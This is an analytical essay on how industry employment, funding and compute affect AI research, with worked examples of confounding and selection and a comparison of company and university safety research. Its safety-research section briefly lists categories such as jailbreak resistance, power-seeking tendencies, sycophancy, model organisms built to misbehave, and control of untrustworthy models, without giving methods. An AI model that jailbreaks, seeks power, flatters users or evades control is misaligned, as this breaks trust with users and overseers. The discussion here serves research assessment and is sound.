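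The effect also applies only to the kind of people companies hire. A professor who has never wanted a company job might respond to one differently.

### A gap of 15 points with no effect

Suppose researchers release code for 50% of language-model papers and 80% of theory papers, whoever employs them. Suppose also that companies mostly write about language models and universities mostly write theory. Companies would then release code for a smaller share of their papers than universities, even though the employer has no effect on whether researchers release code for a given type of paper.

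| | Language-model papers | Theory papers | Papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56% |
| Universities | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% = 71% |

Companies are 15 percentage points behind universities in releasing code, even though company and university teams writing on the same topic are equally likely to release it. If the company researchers would have chosen the same topics at universities, they would have released code for 56% of their papers there too. In that case, working at a company has no effect on code release, and the selection effect accounts for all 15 points.

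In this case, topic is a confounder, something that influences both where people work and the outcome. A study can deal with it by comparing company and university papers within the same topic, such as language models or theory, which makes the gap disappear. This works only for measured confounders. Liang and colleagues could adjust for subfield and team size when they compared citations, but no database records how much a researcher cares about sharing.

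### When topic is part of the effect

Now suppose that the company researchers began with the same interests as everyone else and turned to language models because their employers sell them. Had they worked at universities, only 30% of their papers would have been about language models, and 71% of all their papers would have come with code. Working for a company has therefore lowered the share of their papers that come with code by 15 percentage points. A study that compared only papers on the same topic would still find no gap and would miss the whole effect, because topic is now a mediator, a step through which the employer changes the outcome.

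The truth could also lie in between:

| Language-model share if the company researchers had worked at universities | Papers with code at universities | Effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 0 | −15 points |
| 50% | 65% | −9 points | −6 points |
| 30% | 71% | −15 points | 0 |

All three rows are consistent with the same published papers, so analyzing those papers further would not show which row is right.

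Whether a study should adjust for topic depends on the question. To find out whether company teams are more secretive about language models, researchers should compare papers on the same topic. They should not adjust for topic when studying what happens to open code when companies hire theorists, because any resulting change of topic is part of the effect.

Timing can help separate the two roles, because a job at a company can affect only the topics a researcher chooses after joining. Miserocchi and colleagues found signs of both roles. People who later joined one of six top technology firms were already publishing at conferences on core AI subjects at almost twice the rate of future tenure-track academics, and their work leaned further towards AI after the move. But even a topic chosen before joining may reflect company influence if a student picked it in the hope of a job at Google. Adjusting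 for that earlier topic would then remove some of the influence a study was meant to measure.

### Where selection comes from

Researchers choose employers partly for the work. Someone who wants to train very large models has more reason to leave a university department with four GPUs than someone who studies AI and the law. People who care about publishing may also avoid secretive employers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports the data company Zeki's view that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it less attractive to research-minded staff. A company that attracts people with little interest in publishing will have few papers per researcher even if it never blocks a paper.

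Companies also hire people who are already successful, which may explain part of their lead in citations. Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether success leads to company jobs by following about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors with similar review scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The increase was largest for students and postdocs. Publication success therefore affects who becomes a company researcher, so a record built before the move is not evidence of the company's effect.

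Screening papers before publication can create a gap between company and university research. Suppose companies and universities each write 100 papers, and 30 in each group reveal a flaw in a product. Universities publish all of theirs, while companies block half of the papers that reveal a flaw. Only 15 of the 85 published company papers, or 18%, then reveal a flaw, compared with 30% of university papers, even though both groups found flaws at the same rate.

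There is good evidence that companies screen research before publication. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, note that technology companies' scientists generally need approval to publish. They cite a paper in which Facebook employees reported that an intervention had reduced hate speech, and say they know of no published Facebook research on interventions that failed. Screening can also change a paper's wording. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". In one case, a senior manager told authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". A researcher analysing the content of the final paper would attribute the manager's preferences to the authors.

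Screening counts as an effect of companies when the outcome is what everyone else gets to read, but it distorts any estimate of what company researchers study.

Limiting a sample to highly cited papers can create a gap between companies and universities that doesn't exist among all papers. Suppose companies and universities each write 1,000 papers and release code for 600 of them. Company papers have a 10% chance of becoming highly cited with or without code, because people notice them anyway. University papers have a 10% chance with code but only 2% without it. The highly cited sample then contains 100 company papers, 60 of them with code, and 68 university papers, also 60 with code. Universities appear to release code 88% of the time and companies 60%, although the rate among all papers is 60% for both. Anyone who used the annotations from the study of values in 100 highly cited papers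 to compare companies with universities would face this problem.

Finally, records can put papers in the wrong group. If a student writes a paper at Meta but lists only her university, the paper is counted as university research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 social media papers in leading general science journals. Readers could identify a link to industry from the paper itself in 20% of cases, but the team found ties for 49% when they searched public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment involving Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

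Suppose that teams with industry ties release code for 50% of their papers and independent teams for 80%. In every hundred papers, a study that relied on visible ties would count 20 as tied and 80 as independent, even though 29 of those 80 have hidden ties. About 69% of those 80 would have code, so the measured gap would be 19 points instead of 30. Random errors like this usually make differences look smaller, but errors related to the outcome can push the result either way. For instance, if a database fails to record the employer mainly for company reports without code, companies will look more open than they are.

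### What an employer does to one researcher

The question of whether industry changes AI research can mean whether a company job changes a researcher's work, whether company money changes a paper, or whether the presence of companies changes the whole field. These questions need different evidence and could have different answers.

The best available way to measure how a job affects a researcher's output is to follow people who change jobs. Comparing their output before and after the move isn't enough, because output also changes with age and with fashions in the field. Comparing professors who leave with those who stay is better but still risky, because those who stay may be more settled in other ways. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared people who left universities for industry with people who moved from one university to another, matching them by field, age and year. Both groups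 had shown they were willing to change jobs.

If leavers went from three papers a year to one while the university movers stayed at three, the estimated effect would be a loss of two papers a year. This assumes that the leavers' output would have changed in the same way as the university movers' if they had not joined companies. Akcigit and colleagues checked the years before the move and found no sign that the groups were already diverging. That supports the assumption, but it can't rule out that some researchers suddenly lost interest in writing papers and took company jobs for that reason.

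Both studies found that researchers published much less after joining companies, but the meaning of that result also depends on the comparison group. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined top firms with people who started tenure-track jobs, where the pressure to publish is unusually strong. Their estimate therefore reflects both how much company jobs discourage publishing and how much the tenure track encourages it.

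Researchers can also use a sudden change in company policy as a test. If one laboratory restricts publication and a similar one doesn't, they can compare the two before and after the change. This assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, which is doubtful for DeepMind. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki's data. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Nolan reports that the laboratory also reorganised around its Gemini models over the same period. Following the same people throughout would remove the effect of staff turnover but not of the new priorities. Zeki tracked jobs, not papers, so its figures don't measure how the publication rules affected research.

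### What funding does to one paper

Comparing applicants who narrowly won company grants with those who narrowly lost would work only if a score determined who got the money and applicants couldn't manipulate their scores to pass the cutoff. Miserocchi and colleagues tried to compare ICLR papers on either side of an average review score of 6, but found no significant jump in acceptance there, because editors also use their own judgement. A company committee that picks its favourites from a shortlist would cause the same problem.

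Awarding grants by lottery avoids selection bias. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants at random among applicants who had passed peer review. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used this lottery to compare winners and losers among 88 researchers, whom they followed for an average of 3.8 years. The design is therefore practical, but a sample this small can detect only large effects, and the lottery distributed public money for health research rather than company money for AI research. A company could assign its faculty awards the same way, but the result would still depend on what the losers did next, since some of them would find money elsewhere.

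The AI studies described so far had nothing like this. Gnewuch and Ruas, for example, simply compared papers by funder.

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow field temporarily lost at least 40% of its federal funding, and compared them with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The affected researchers published about 15% less and became roughly twice as likely to be named on a patent. Their private funding rose by 29% in fields that receive any, but their total funding fell by 14%.

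The design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. It also can't fully separate the effect of having less money from the effect of having more company money, because both happened together. Babina and colleagues argue that a shortage alone would not make people patent more, so the source of the money probably matters. Among patents owned by private firms, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. The publications came from PubMed, a biomedical database, so the study provides little direct evidence about AI.

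Companies also give researchers computing power, and a lottery for computing time could measure its separate effect. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) uses something close to such a lottery in XSEDE, an American programme that shared supercomputers among scientists. A committee first judged how much computing time each project needed. Because requests always exceeded supply, XSEDE then cut the recommended amounts by a formula every quarter. Similar projects could therefore get different shares of what they needed, depending on how busy the system was. The design assumes that busy quarters didn't attract different kinds of project.

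Across 711 XSEDE projects, 10% more computing time led to 15% more papers. Researchers with more time also chose newer and less popular topics, and their papers received fewer citations, though they didn't appear in worse journals. This doesn't contradict the link between computing power and citations in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. Successful AI groups can afford more chips, which would produce that link even if chips had no effect on citations. The XSEDE result suggests that computing power alone doesn't push researchers towards crowded subjects. A company's goals might, but the result doesn't test this, because XSEDE let scientists choose their own goals.

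### What industry does to a whole field

The designs above assume that the company job, grant or computing time didn't affect the comparison group. *Potential Outcomes Framework in a Nutshell*, a teaching note, calls this assumption "no interference" and gives the example of a job-training programme. If trainees teach their new skills to people outside the programme, those people no longer show what would have happened without the programme.

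AI researchers influence each other's work. Those at universities read company papers, build on PyTorch and teach students who want jobs at OpenAI. The more companies influence university research in this way, the less of their effect a comparison between the two groups can detect. Suppose that without companies 30% of all papers would be about language models, and that companies raise this to 60% at both companies and universities. The gap between the two groups would be zero, even though the effect on the field would be 30 points.

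Conversely, a field can change even if none of its members do. *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) uses medical history and mathematical models to argue that industry funding can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it. For example, ten scientists might study whether a product is safe, five with methods that tend to find harm and five with methods that tend not to. A company could fund only the second five and never interfere with their work. If the funding helped them publish more, get better jobs and train more students, most papers would eventually find no harm, but a study of each scientist's opinions before and after the grant would find no change.

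Social media research has a pattern that could have arisen this way. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation, and rare in papers on the dynamics of the platforms. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Companies may have drawn these researchers towards studying user behaviour, or picked researchers who already studied it. The team says it can't definitively show that funding redirected anyone's attention.

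Researchers can study a whole field by comparing it with others, as Ahmed and Wahed did with other computer science conferences. But AI companies have probably also hired from any field similar enough to AI to make a good comparison.

Another approach is to study what happens when a dominant funder leaves. The US Department of Defense was among the largest funders of American university research between 1945 and 1970. Political pressure then reduced that funding by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s. *Retreating from Science* finds that the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs fell, as did research output, and that early-career researchers with military funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities. Because the cuts were political, they are less likely to reflect a loss of scientific promise. Attributing the decline to the cuts still requires assuming that the fields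 that relied on military money would otherwise have kept pace with the rest.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a large company abruptly closing a grant programme for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a merger. If university researchers who had not received its grants also left the subject, while work on similar subjects held steady, that would be fairly good evidence that the company had been setting their agenda. But this would measure only the effect of one company leaving a field that other companies still dominated.

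## What happens to researchers' work when they join companies

Economists have followed thousands of researchers from universities into companies to see how their output changes. They mostly use difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change over time from another's:

Effect = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

Here *L* is the average output of people who leave for companies, *U* is that of the comparison group, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the move. The result depends heavily on who is in the comparison group. Suppose these are papers per year:

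| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for a company | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Moved to another university | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Stayed put | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, the output of researchers who left for industry fell by two papers a year relative to those who stayed, but by only one relative to those who moved to another university. Half of the apparent effect of industry therefore comes from changing jobs, which means leaving collaborators behind and setting up again somewhere new. The same problem affects pay, since people who change jobs often get a raise wherever they go. This is another reason Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with those who moved between universities.

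Comparing researchers who join companies with those who change jobs in other ways accounts for effects common to all job changes, but not for differences in why people moved. To check whether the two groups were already on different paths, analysts use an event study, which repeats the comparison for each year before and after the move. Estimates close to zero in the years before the move suggest that the groups were on similar paths.

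### Fewer papers and more patents

Akcigit and colleagues studied moves made between 2004 and 2018. They left out the year just before each move, because people who are looking for a job may already be working less at their old one. These are the estimated effects of leaving for industry:

| Years after the move | Chance of publishing any paper that year | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 points | −25% |
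| 1 | −29 points | −49% |
| 2 | −29 points | −59% |
| 3 | −30 points | −65% |

Before they moved to companies, the researchers had a 65% chance of publishing in a given year, so a drop of 30 percentage points cuts that chance nearly in half. The one-third reduction reported in the paper doesn't match its table. Allowing for the margin of error, the number of papers had fallen by between about 57% and 71% after three years. The decline is gradual, probably because people spend their first year or two at a company publishing work they did at a university. It hadn't clearly levelled off by the third year, so the long-run effect could be larger.

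Researchers who joined companies patented 530% more after the move, but from a very low base. Their average rose from 0.06 patents a year to about 0.4. They had averaged 2.1 papers a year before the move, and they lost roughly four papers for every patent they gained. The patent estimate is very imprecise, and the true rate after the move could be anywhere from about twice to 18 times the earlier rate.

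The pay of AI researchers who left for industry rose by 63% relative to that of researchers who moved between universities, compared with 23% for scientists in all fields. Some of this may be compensation for giving up publication. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), Schneier and Sanders cite research showing that people accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that allow publishing than for similar jobs that forbid it. If so, the researchers who take the higher pay and stop publishing are probably those who mind stopping least.

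The biggest weakness of the comparison is that the two groups of movers were quite different to begin with. University movers averaged 3.4 papers a year before moving, against 2.1 for leavers, and leavers earned about 37% less. The leavers seem to include many postdocs and the university movers many established professors, even though the analysis compares people of the same age. It is reassuring that the two groups' output was changing at similar rates before the move. But a postdoc who can't find a permanent university job might have published less in the following years even without joining a company, in which case the estimate wrongly attributes part of the decline to industry.

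The 65% figure is based only on people who stayed outside universities for the year of the move and the three years after it, so it excludes those who soon went back. It is also an average across all employers outside higher education, including Google, banks and hospitals, and leavers over 45 often went into health care. The figure may therefore not be right for any one type of employer.

There could also be a measurement problem. The team linked papers to payroll records partly through the employer printed on each paper, and companies were harder to match than universities, many of which could be identified by an exact tax number. Match rates were stable over time and across fields, but if they were lower for company papers, some of the missing papers were published but never linked to their authors.

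Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar decline with different data, which makes a large measurement error less likely. They used online job profiles instead of payroll records, and papers at 89 computer science conferences instead of papers of every kind. They followed about 30,000 people who joined either one of six top technology firms or the tenure track, from five years before the move to five years after it.

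| Conference papers per year | Firm movers, year before the move | Estimated effect after five years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | −0.28 | −57% |
| AI | 0.21 | −0.10 | −46% |
| Other computer science | 0.28 | −0.18 | −65% |

The loss is measured relative to new tenure-track academics, whose output dipped after the move and then started growing again. The percentages therefore include both papers that researchers stopped writing after joining companies and some growth in output that they missed.

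I find the overall decline convincing because the two studies differ in almost every design choice that could have produced it by accident. But neither includes anyone who moved after 2018, since each needed several years of data after the move. So they can't show what happens to people who join companies now, when some laboratories have become much more careful about what they publish.

### What a conference acceptance does

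Miserocchi and colleagues also ran the ICLR comparison of accepted and rejected authors, which measures how a publication affects a career. Acceptance made authors more likely to join a top firm, but the comparison does not cover what they worked on after they joined, so it is not evidence of how companies affect research.

Comparing accepted and rejected authors directly would have been unfair, because accepted authors had written better papers. The most common referee score was 6.3 for the average accepted author and 4.0 for the average rejected one. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore weighted each rejected author by *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of acceptance given the author's scores, background and job history. A rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance counts four times, and one with a 20% chance counts a quarter. After weighting, the typical scores were identical,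 but average scores still differed by 0.4 points, so accepted papers may have been slightly better.

Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised men's chance of working at a top firm by 9.4 percentage points after three years but did not change their chance of getting a tenure-track job. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points within a year or two and had no lasting effect on employment at top firms. The result for women is less certain because the sample included only 728 of them.

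Firms tend to hire researchers who have just had a success, which at a large conference is partly luck. Someone who has had an unusually good year will probably have a more ordinary one next, whoever employs them, so this could explain part of the fall in output after researchers join a company. Universities also hire people after good years, so comparing these researchers with new tenure-track academics should remove some of this effect. It may not remove all of it, because firms seem to respond more strongly than universities to AI papers.

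### How many papers are missing

Miserocchi and colleagues use the comparison of movers to estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science are missing from the public literature each year because researchers chose top firms over academic jobs. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and explain how it could be too high or too low.

The estimated drop in publications after researchers join a company would be too large if they write more than usual just before they move, in the hope of attracting an offer, because their output would then have fallen back even at a university. The estimate would be too small if they were getting steadily more productive and would have kept improving. In both cases, future firm employees would publish more and more before the move. They do so for AI papers, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

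The estimated number of missing AI papers depends heavily on how many the researchers would have written at a university. The figures for AI and for other areas are both consistent with multiplying the loss per researcher by about 10,700 people. If each would have written 0.05 fewer AI papers a year than the estimate assumes (one fewer every 20 years), the number of missing AI papers would drop from 1,050 to about 500. If each would have written 0.05 more, it would rise to about 1,600. The figure for other areas is probably more reliable, because the two groups' output in those areas was growing at about the same rate before the move.

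The calculation also assumes that researchers who joined Google would otherwise have had tenure-track jobs, but universities have a limited number of those. Among people who finished doctorates in 2020, 15% were on the tenure track three years later. A researcher who turned down Google might have joined a smaller company and published just as little. And when a researcher turns down a university post, the university usually hires someone else, who also writes papers. So 1,050 is a reasonable guess at how many papers these researchers didn't publish, but the field as a whole has probably lost fewer.

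### Whether the remaining papers are better

The studies disagree about what happens to the quality of movers' work, at least as far as citations can measure it. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined top firms became more likely to produce a highly cited AI paper, meaning one in the top tenth by citations over the next three years. Here are their estimates converted into researchers per thousand, with the last column adding the effect after five years to the rate before the move:

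| Researchers per 1,000 who in a given year publish | Year before the move | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI paper that someone cites | 119 | 83 |
| A highly cited AI paper | 8 | 12 |
| Any other computer science paper that someone cites | 161 | 78 |
| Another highly cited computer science paper | 15 | 11 |

An increase from 8 to 12 per thousand is a 50% rise, but only four more people in every thousand. The estimated increase varied between two and five per thousand from year to year, and in the third year it was too small to distinguish from zero.

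Jurowetzki and colleagues got less favourable results in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a study of 60,701 AI researchers, about 8% of whom had moved from universities to industry. They compared the movers with similar academics who stayed. The movers' citation ranking rose after the move, but the gain was temporary. A later study by some of the same people, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), reports that movers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact.

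The earlier study also found that researchers in industry had about twice as many citations per paper as academics, which it suggests could reflect companies "cherry picking" established or rising researchers. The later study found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. According to Schneier and Sanders, that study's model implies that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This figure compares two extremes, so it doesn't measure the difference between good researchers and ordinary ones.

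The studies conflict less over novelty than they seem to. Miserocchi and colleagues didn't measure it, and a paper can be both conventional and highly cited, as Liang and colleagues found company papers generally tend to be. The studies do disagree about citations, and there are three plausible explanations.

The studies' findings may differ partly because they measured different things. Suppose a researcher writes four papers at a university, each more highly cited than 60% of papers in the field. At a company she writes three, which rank above 95%, 20% and 20%. Her average has fallen from 60 to 45, but she now has a paper in the top tenth and didn't before. A study of average impact would record a decline, while a study of top papers would record an improvement. Citations to company papers do tend to follow this pattern. A few papers are cited very heavily, but the median company paper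 is cited no more than the median university paper.

The choice of comparison group could also affect the results. Academics who stay in their jobs already have laboratories, students and grants. New tenure-track academics have to build all of these while they learn to teach, which might delay their best work. Researchers who move to firms could therefore look good next to new academics and mediocre next to those who stayed, even though the movers' own papers are the same in both comparisons.

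The samples differ too. Miserocchi and colleagues counted only moves to six of the largest technology firms, while *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* covered moves to industry more broadly. Google, Microsoft and Facebook account for most of the citation advantage of company papers, so researchers who join those firms may well do better on citations than those who join other companies.

I suspect the first explanation matters most, because it also fits the sharp fall in the number of papers. If a company lets its staff publish only their more impressive results, movers will have fewer cited papers and a larger share of big successes even if the quality of their research hasn't changed. Researchers could check this by calculating both the average and the top-tenth measure for the same movers and comparing the results with those for both groups of academics.

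### Subjects, code and values

A company job could change what researchers study, what they present as important and how much they share. There is some evidence that it changes what they study. Miserocchi and colleagues sorted movers' papers by the type of conference that published them, which allows a rough comparison of the same people before and after. AI made up 43% of firm movers' papers in the year before the move. Subtracting the estimated losses from each area gives a share of about 54% five years later. The share rose because they published fewer AI papers but cut back even more on other subjects.

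The losses outside AI were uneven:

| Area | Change in papers after five years |
|---|---|
| Security, human-computer interaction, computational biology and related areas | −87% |
| Software engineering, robotics and related areas | −77% |
| Databases, networks and other infrastructure | −56% |

The first figure is dramatic partly because these researchers already wrote little in that area, about one paper every 24 years. Within AI, the decline was largest in core AI and computer vision and smallest in language processing.

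This pattern could arise because companies keep more of the work secret or because they move researchers onto subjects where a company has an advantage. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that secrecy explains most of the decline, since the decline affects every part of AI and other research shows that researchers who move to companies patent much more. They think language processing may have declined less because companies have the computing power and data to train large models. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Publication records can't show whether a researcher who stops publishing on robotics is still working on robots in private or has given them up.

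Conference areas are also too broad to show the changes in topic that people care about most. The study would count a paper on fairness and a paper on targeting adverts as the same subject if both appeared at the same AI conference. Miserocchi and colleagues expect work on fairness, bias and theory to suffer when researchers join firms, but they leave testing this to future research. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* also leaves it to later work to compare researchers' topics before and after the move.

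Neither Miserocchi and colleagues nor Akcigit and colleagues measured whether people who join companies release less code or emphasise different values. Researchers could extend these studies by following the same careers, checking each paper for a link to code, and comparing the change among people who joined companies with the change among people who moved between universities. They could also classify the merits each paper claims and make the same comparison.

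Many researchers stop publishing after they join companies, and those who stop may differ from those who continue, which makes it hard to measure how the move affects their work. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, and 50 of them always release their code while the other 50 never do. They all join companies, where 30 of the sharers and 10 of the non-sharers stop publishing. Code now comes with 20 of the 60 remaining papers, so the rate has dropped from 50% to 33% although nobody who still publishes has changed their habits. Following only people who published both before and after the move would avoid this mistake, but their employers still let them publish, and they may be the people whose work changes least when they join a company.

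## Which safety questions companies and universities study

Safety research is research meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Researchers who count it disagree about which harms to include and whether to include work on what happens after a model's release. Their choices affect how companies and universities compare.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, count only technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This leaves out policy research, corrections to models already in use, and tests for stereotypes, hate speech and privacy violations. Strauss and colleagues include both technical and policy research, at any stage from training to everyday use, that identifies or reduces harm or makes models more reliable.

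| Type of research | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | Included | Included |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | Included | Included |
| Audits for bias | Mostly excluded | Included |
| Hallucination (presenting false statements as fact) | Unclear | Included |

It is unclear whether research on hallucination fits the narrow definition. That definition covers honesty, meaning that a system accurately reports what it believes, and a chatbot that invents a court case may have no belief to misreport. But Delaney and colleagues list fewer hallucinations among the benefits of honesty research, so two people could reasonably classify the same paper differently.

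The broad definition adds bias research, which is more prominent at universities than at companies. A study that uses the narrow definition will therefore tend to make universities look less active in safety.

A definition of safety can also be too broad to mean much. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched for work up to 2019 on subjects including ethics, privacy, fairness and explainability. The journal with the most technical articles in their results was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems" were among the most common keywords. Much of this work was probably ordinary applied research on models that happen to be easy to explain.

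Some researchers treat safety and ethics as separate fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and existing harms, while the safety papers focused more on risks that might come from AI's growing abilities. Both addressed transparency and weak governance.

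A language model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the tension between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss that tension, but a paper could get the lowest engagement score by not mentioning the other field. The figure is therefore better evidence that the two groups rarely discuss each other's work than that they deliberately avoid doing so.

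### Safety papers from five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues made the main comparison between sectors, using a set of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the figures use fractional counting.

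| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, counted whole | 383 | 795 |
| Safety papers, counted fractionally | 255 | 438 |
| All generative AI papers, counted fractionally | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety papers as a share of the fractional total | 17% | 12% |
| Citations to all generative AI papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Average citations per generative AI paper | 78 | 22 |

The paper also gives fractional totals of 1,272 and 3,140 for "all generative AI" research. These are lower than the totals in the table by exactly the number of safety papers, so they must exclude safety research. Using the table's totals, which include it, companies devoted a slightly larger share of their published work to safety than universities did.

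Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The companies' lead mostly disappears in the number of safety papers, although Google DeepMind still published more than any of the universities.

Differences in topic don't seem to explain the citation gap. After Strauss and colleagues adjusted for safety category, company papers had about a 9% chance of being in the most-cited 1%, compared with 1–2% or less for university papers. The true gap in total citations is probably larger, because the data left out OpenAI's main paper on training language models with human feedback. That paper had about 13,000 citations, while all of OpenAI's generative AI papers in the data had a combined 17,709.

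### What the safety papers were about

A language model put each safety paper in one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, which means making models act as people intend
- ethics and bias
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- the safety of AI agents
- risks after release, including addictive or manipulative products

Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their output in both grew quickly. Google DeepMind also stood out for privacy and security. Companies published little on policy or post-release risks throughout the period, and very little on agents. Ethics and bias accounted for a much larger share of universities' citations than of companies'. The paper's results show that company work on ethics and bias was less prominent but not completely absent, although its summary says that only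 academics now pay attention to these topics.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies favour pre-deployment research, which studies a model before release, over post-deployment research, which studies its behaviour and effects in real use. The study's categories are only a rough guide to this split. By its own definitions, sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, belongs under risks after release. But each paper could go in only one category, and the language model that sorted the papers put several company papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or elsewhere. This understates companies' interest in risks after release.

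Papers on testing are also hard to sort by whether they deal with real use. The team used two language models to classify them. The models labeled only about 15–35% as dealing substantively with real use and left many unclassified. The split was similar for companies and universities, so there is little sign that university researchers test models under more realistic conditions.

### Research on high-risk uses

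Using a separate keyword search, the study found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on generative AI address high-risk uses. These percentages are of all generative AI papers, not just those on safety.

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
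| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, addiction and sycophancy | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Any of these | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |

Companies were only 1.7 percentage points behind universities overall, and another 26 company papers over the five years would have closed the gap. The whole gap comes from medicine and misinformation. Across the other six areas, companies were slightly ahead, at about 3.5% compared with 3.2%, although these figures count some papers twice. Companies were also about twice as likely as universities to study accuracy, which makes commercial sense because customers notice a chatbot's false answers.

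The keywords limit how much the percentages can show. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" but not "patient" or "diagnosis", so it probably missed relevant papers. The finance search included any paper that mentioned finance, even those only about predicting share prices. The study classified only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research. The table is reasonable evidence that neither sector published much on these uses, but weak evidence of a difference between them.

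### How far the comparison can be trusted

Five leading companies and six elite American universities can't represent their sectors. A paper from the Technical University of Munich or Tsinghua University would not count unless it had a co-author at one of the 11 institutions. The team also collected research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's or the universities'. An informal write-up by Anthropic could therefore count as a paper, while a similar one by a Stanford laboratory would not.

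The classifier is another weak point. The paper calls it o3-mini, o4-mini and 4o-mini in different places, and reports no test against papers labelled by people. If the model made the same mistakes with company and university papers, the comparison between them would still be roughly right. But company authors may use words like "alignment" more freely, which could make the model more likely to mistake their ordinary product research for safety research. Such errors could explain part of the gap between 17% and 12%, but the citation gap is too large for them to be a likely explanation.

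### Three companies' research from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues studied fewer papers more closely. They found 80 from between January 2022 and July 2024 that met their narrow definition. Each was on the website of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or had a first author from one of those companies. The team chose the best category for each paper from its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. They then predicted how companies' interest in each category would change.

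| Category | Papers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Stays large |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a model's internal numbers into human concepts) | 19 | Stays large |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays large |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stays large |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | Stays small |
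| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Stays small |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Stays small |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 0 | Grows somewhat |

The predictions rest on whether each kind of research helps a company's reputation, helps it deal with regulation or makes its products more useful. Research on human feedback does well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to give illegal advice and more helpful. Model organisms do badly because studying them could alarm the public, encourage new rules and provide evidence in a lawsuit that the company knew its products might be dangerous.

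General incentives don't fully predict what a particular company does. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested this may reflect the company's own values and history. They also thought Anthropic might continue its work on model organisms despite the incentives against it.

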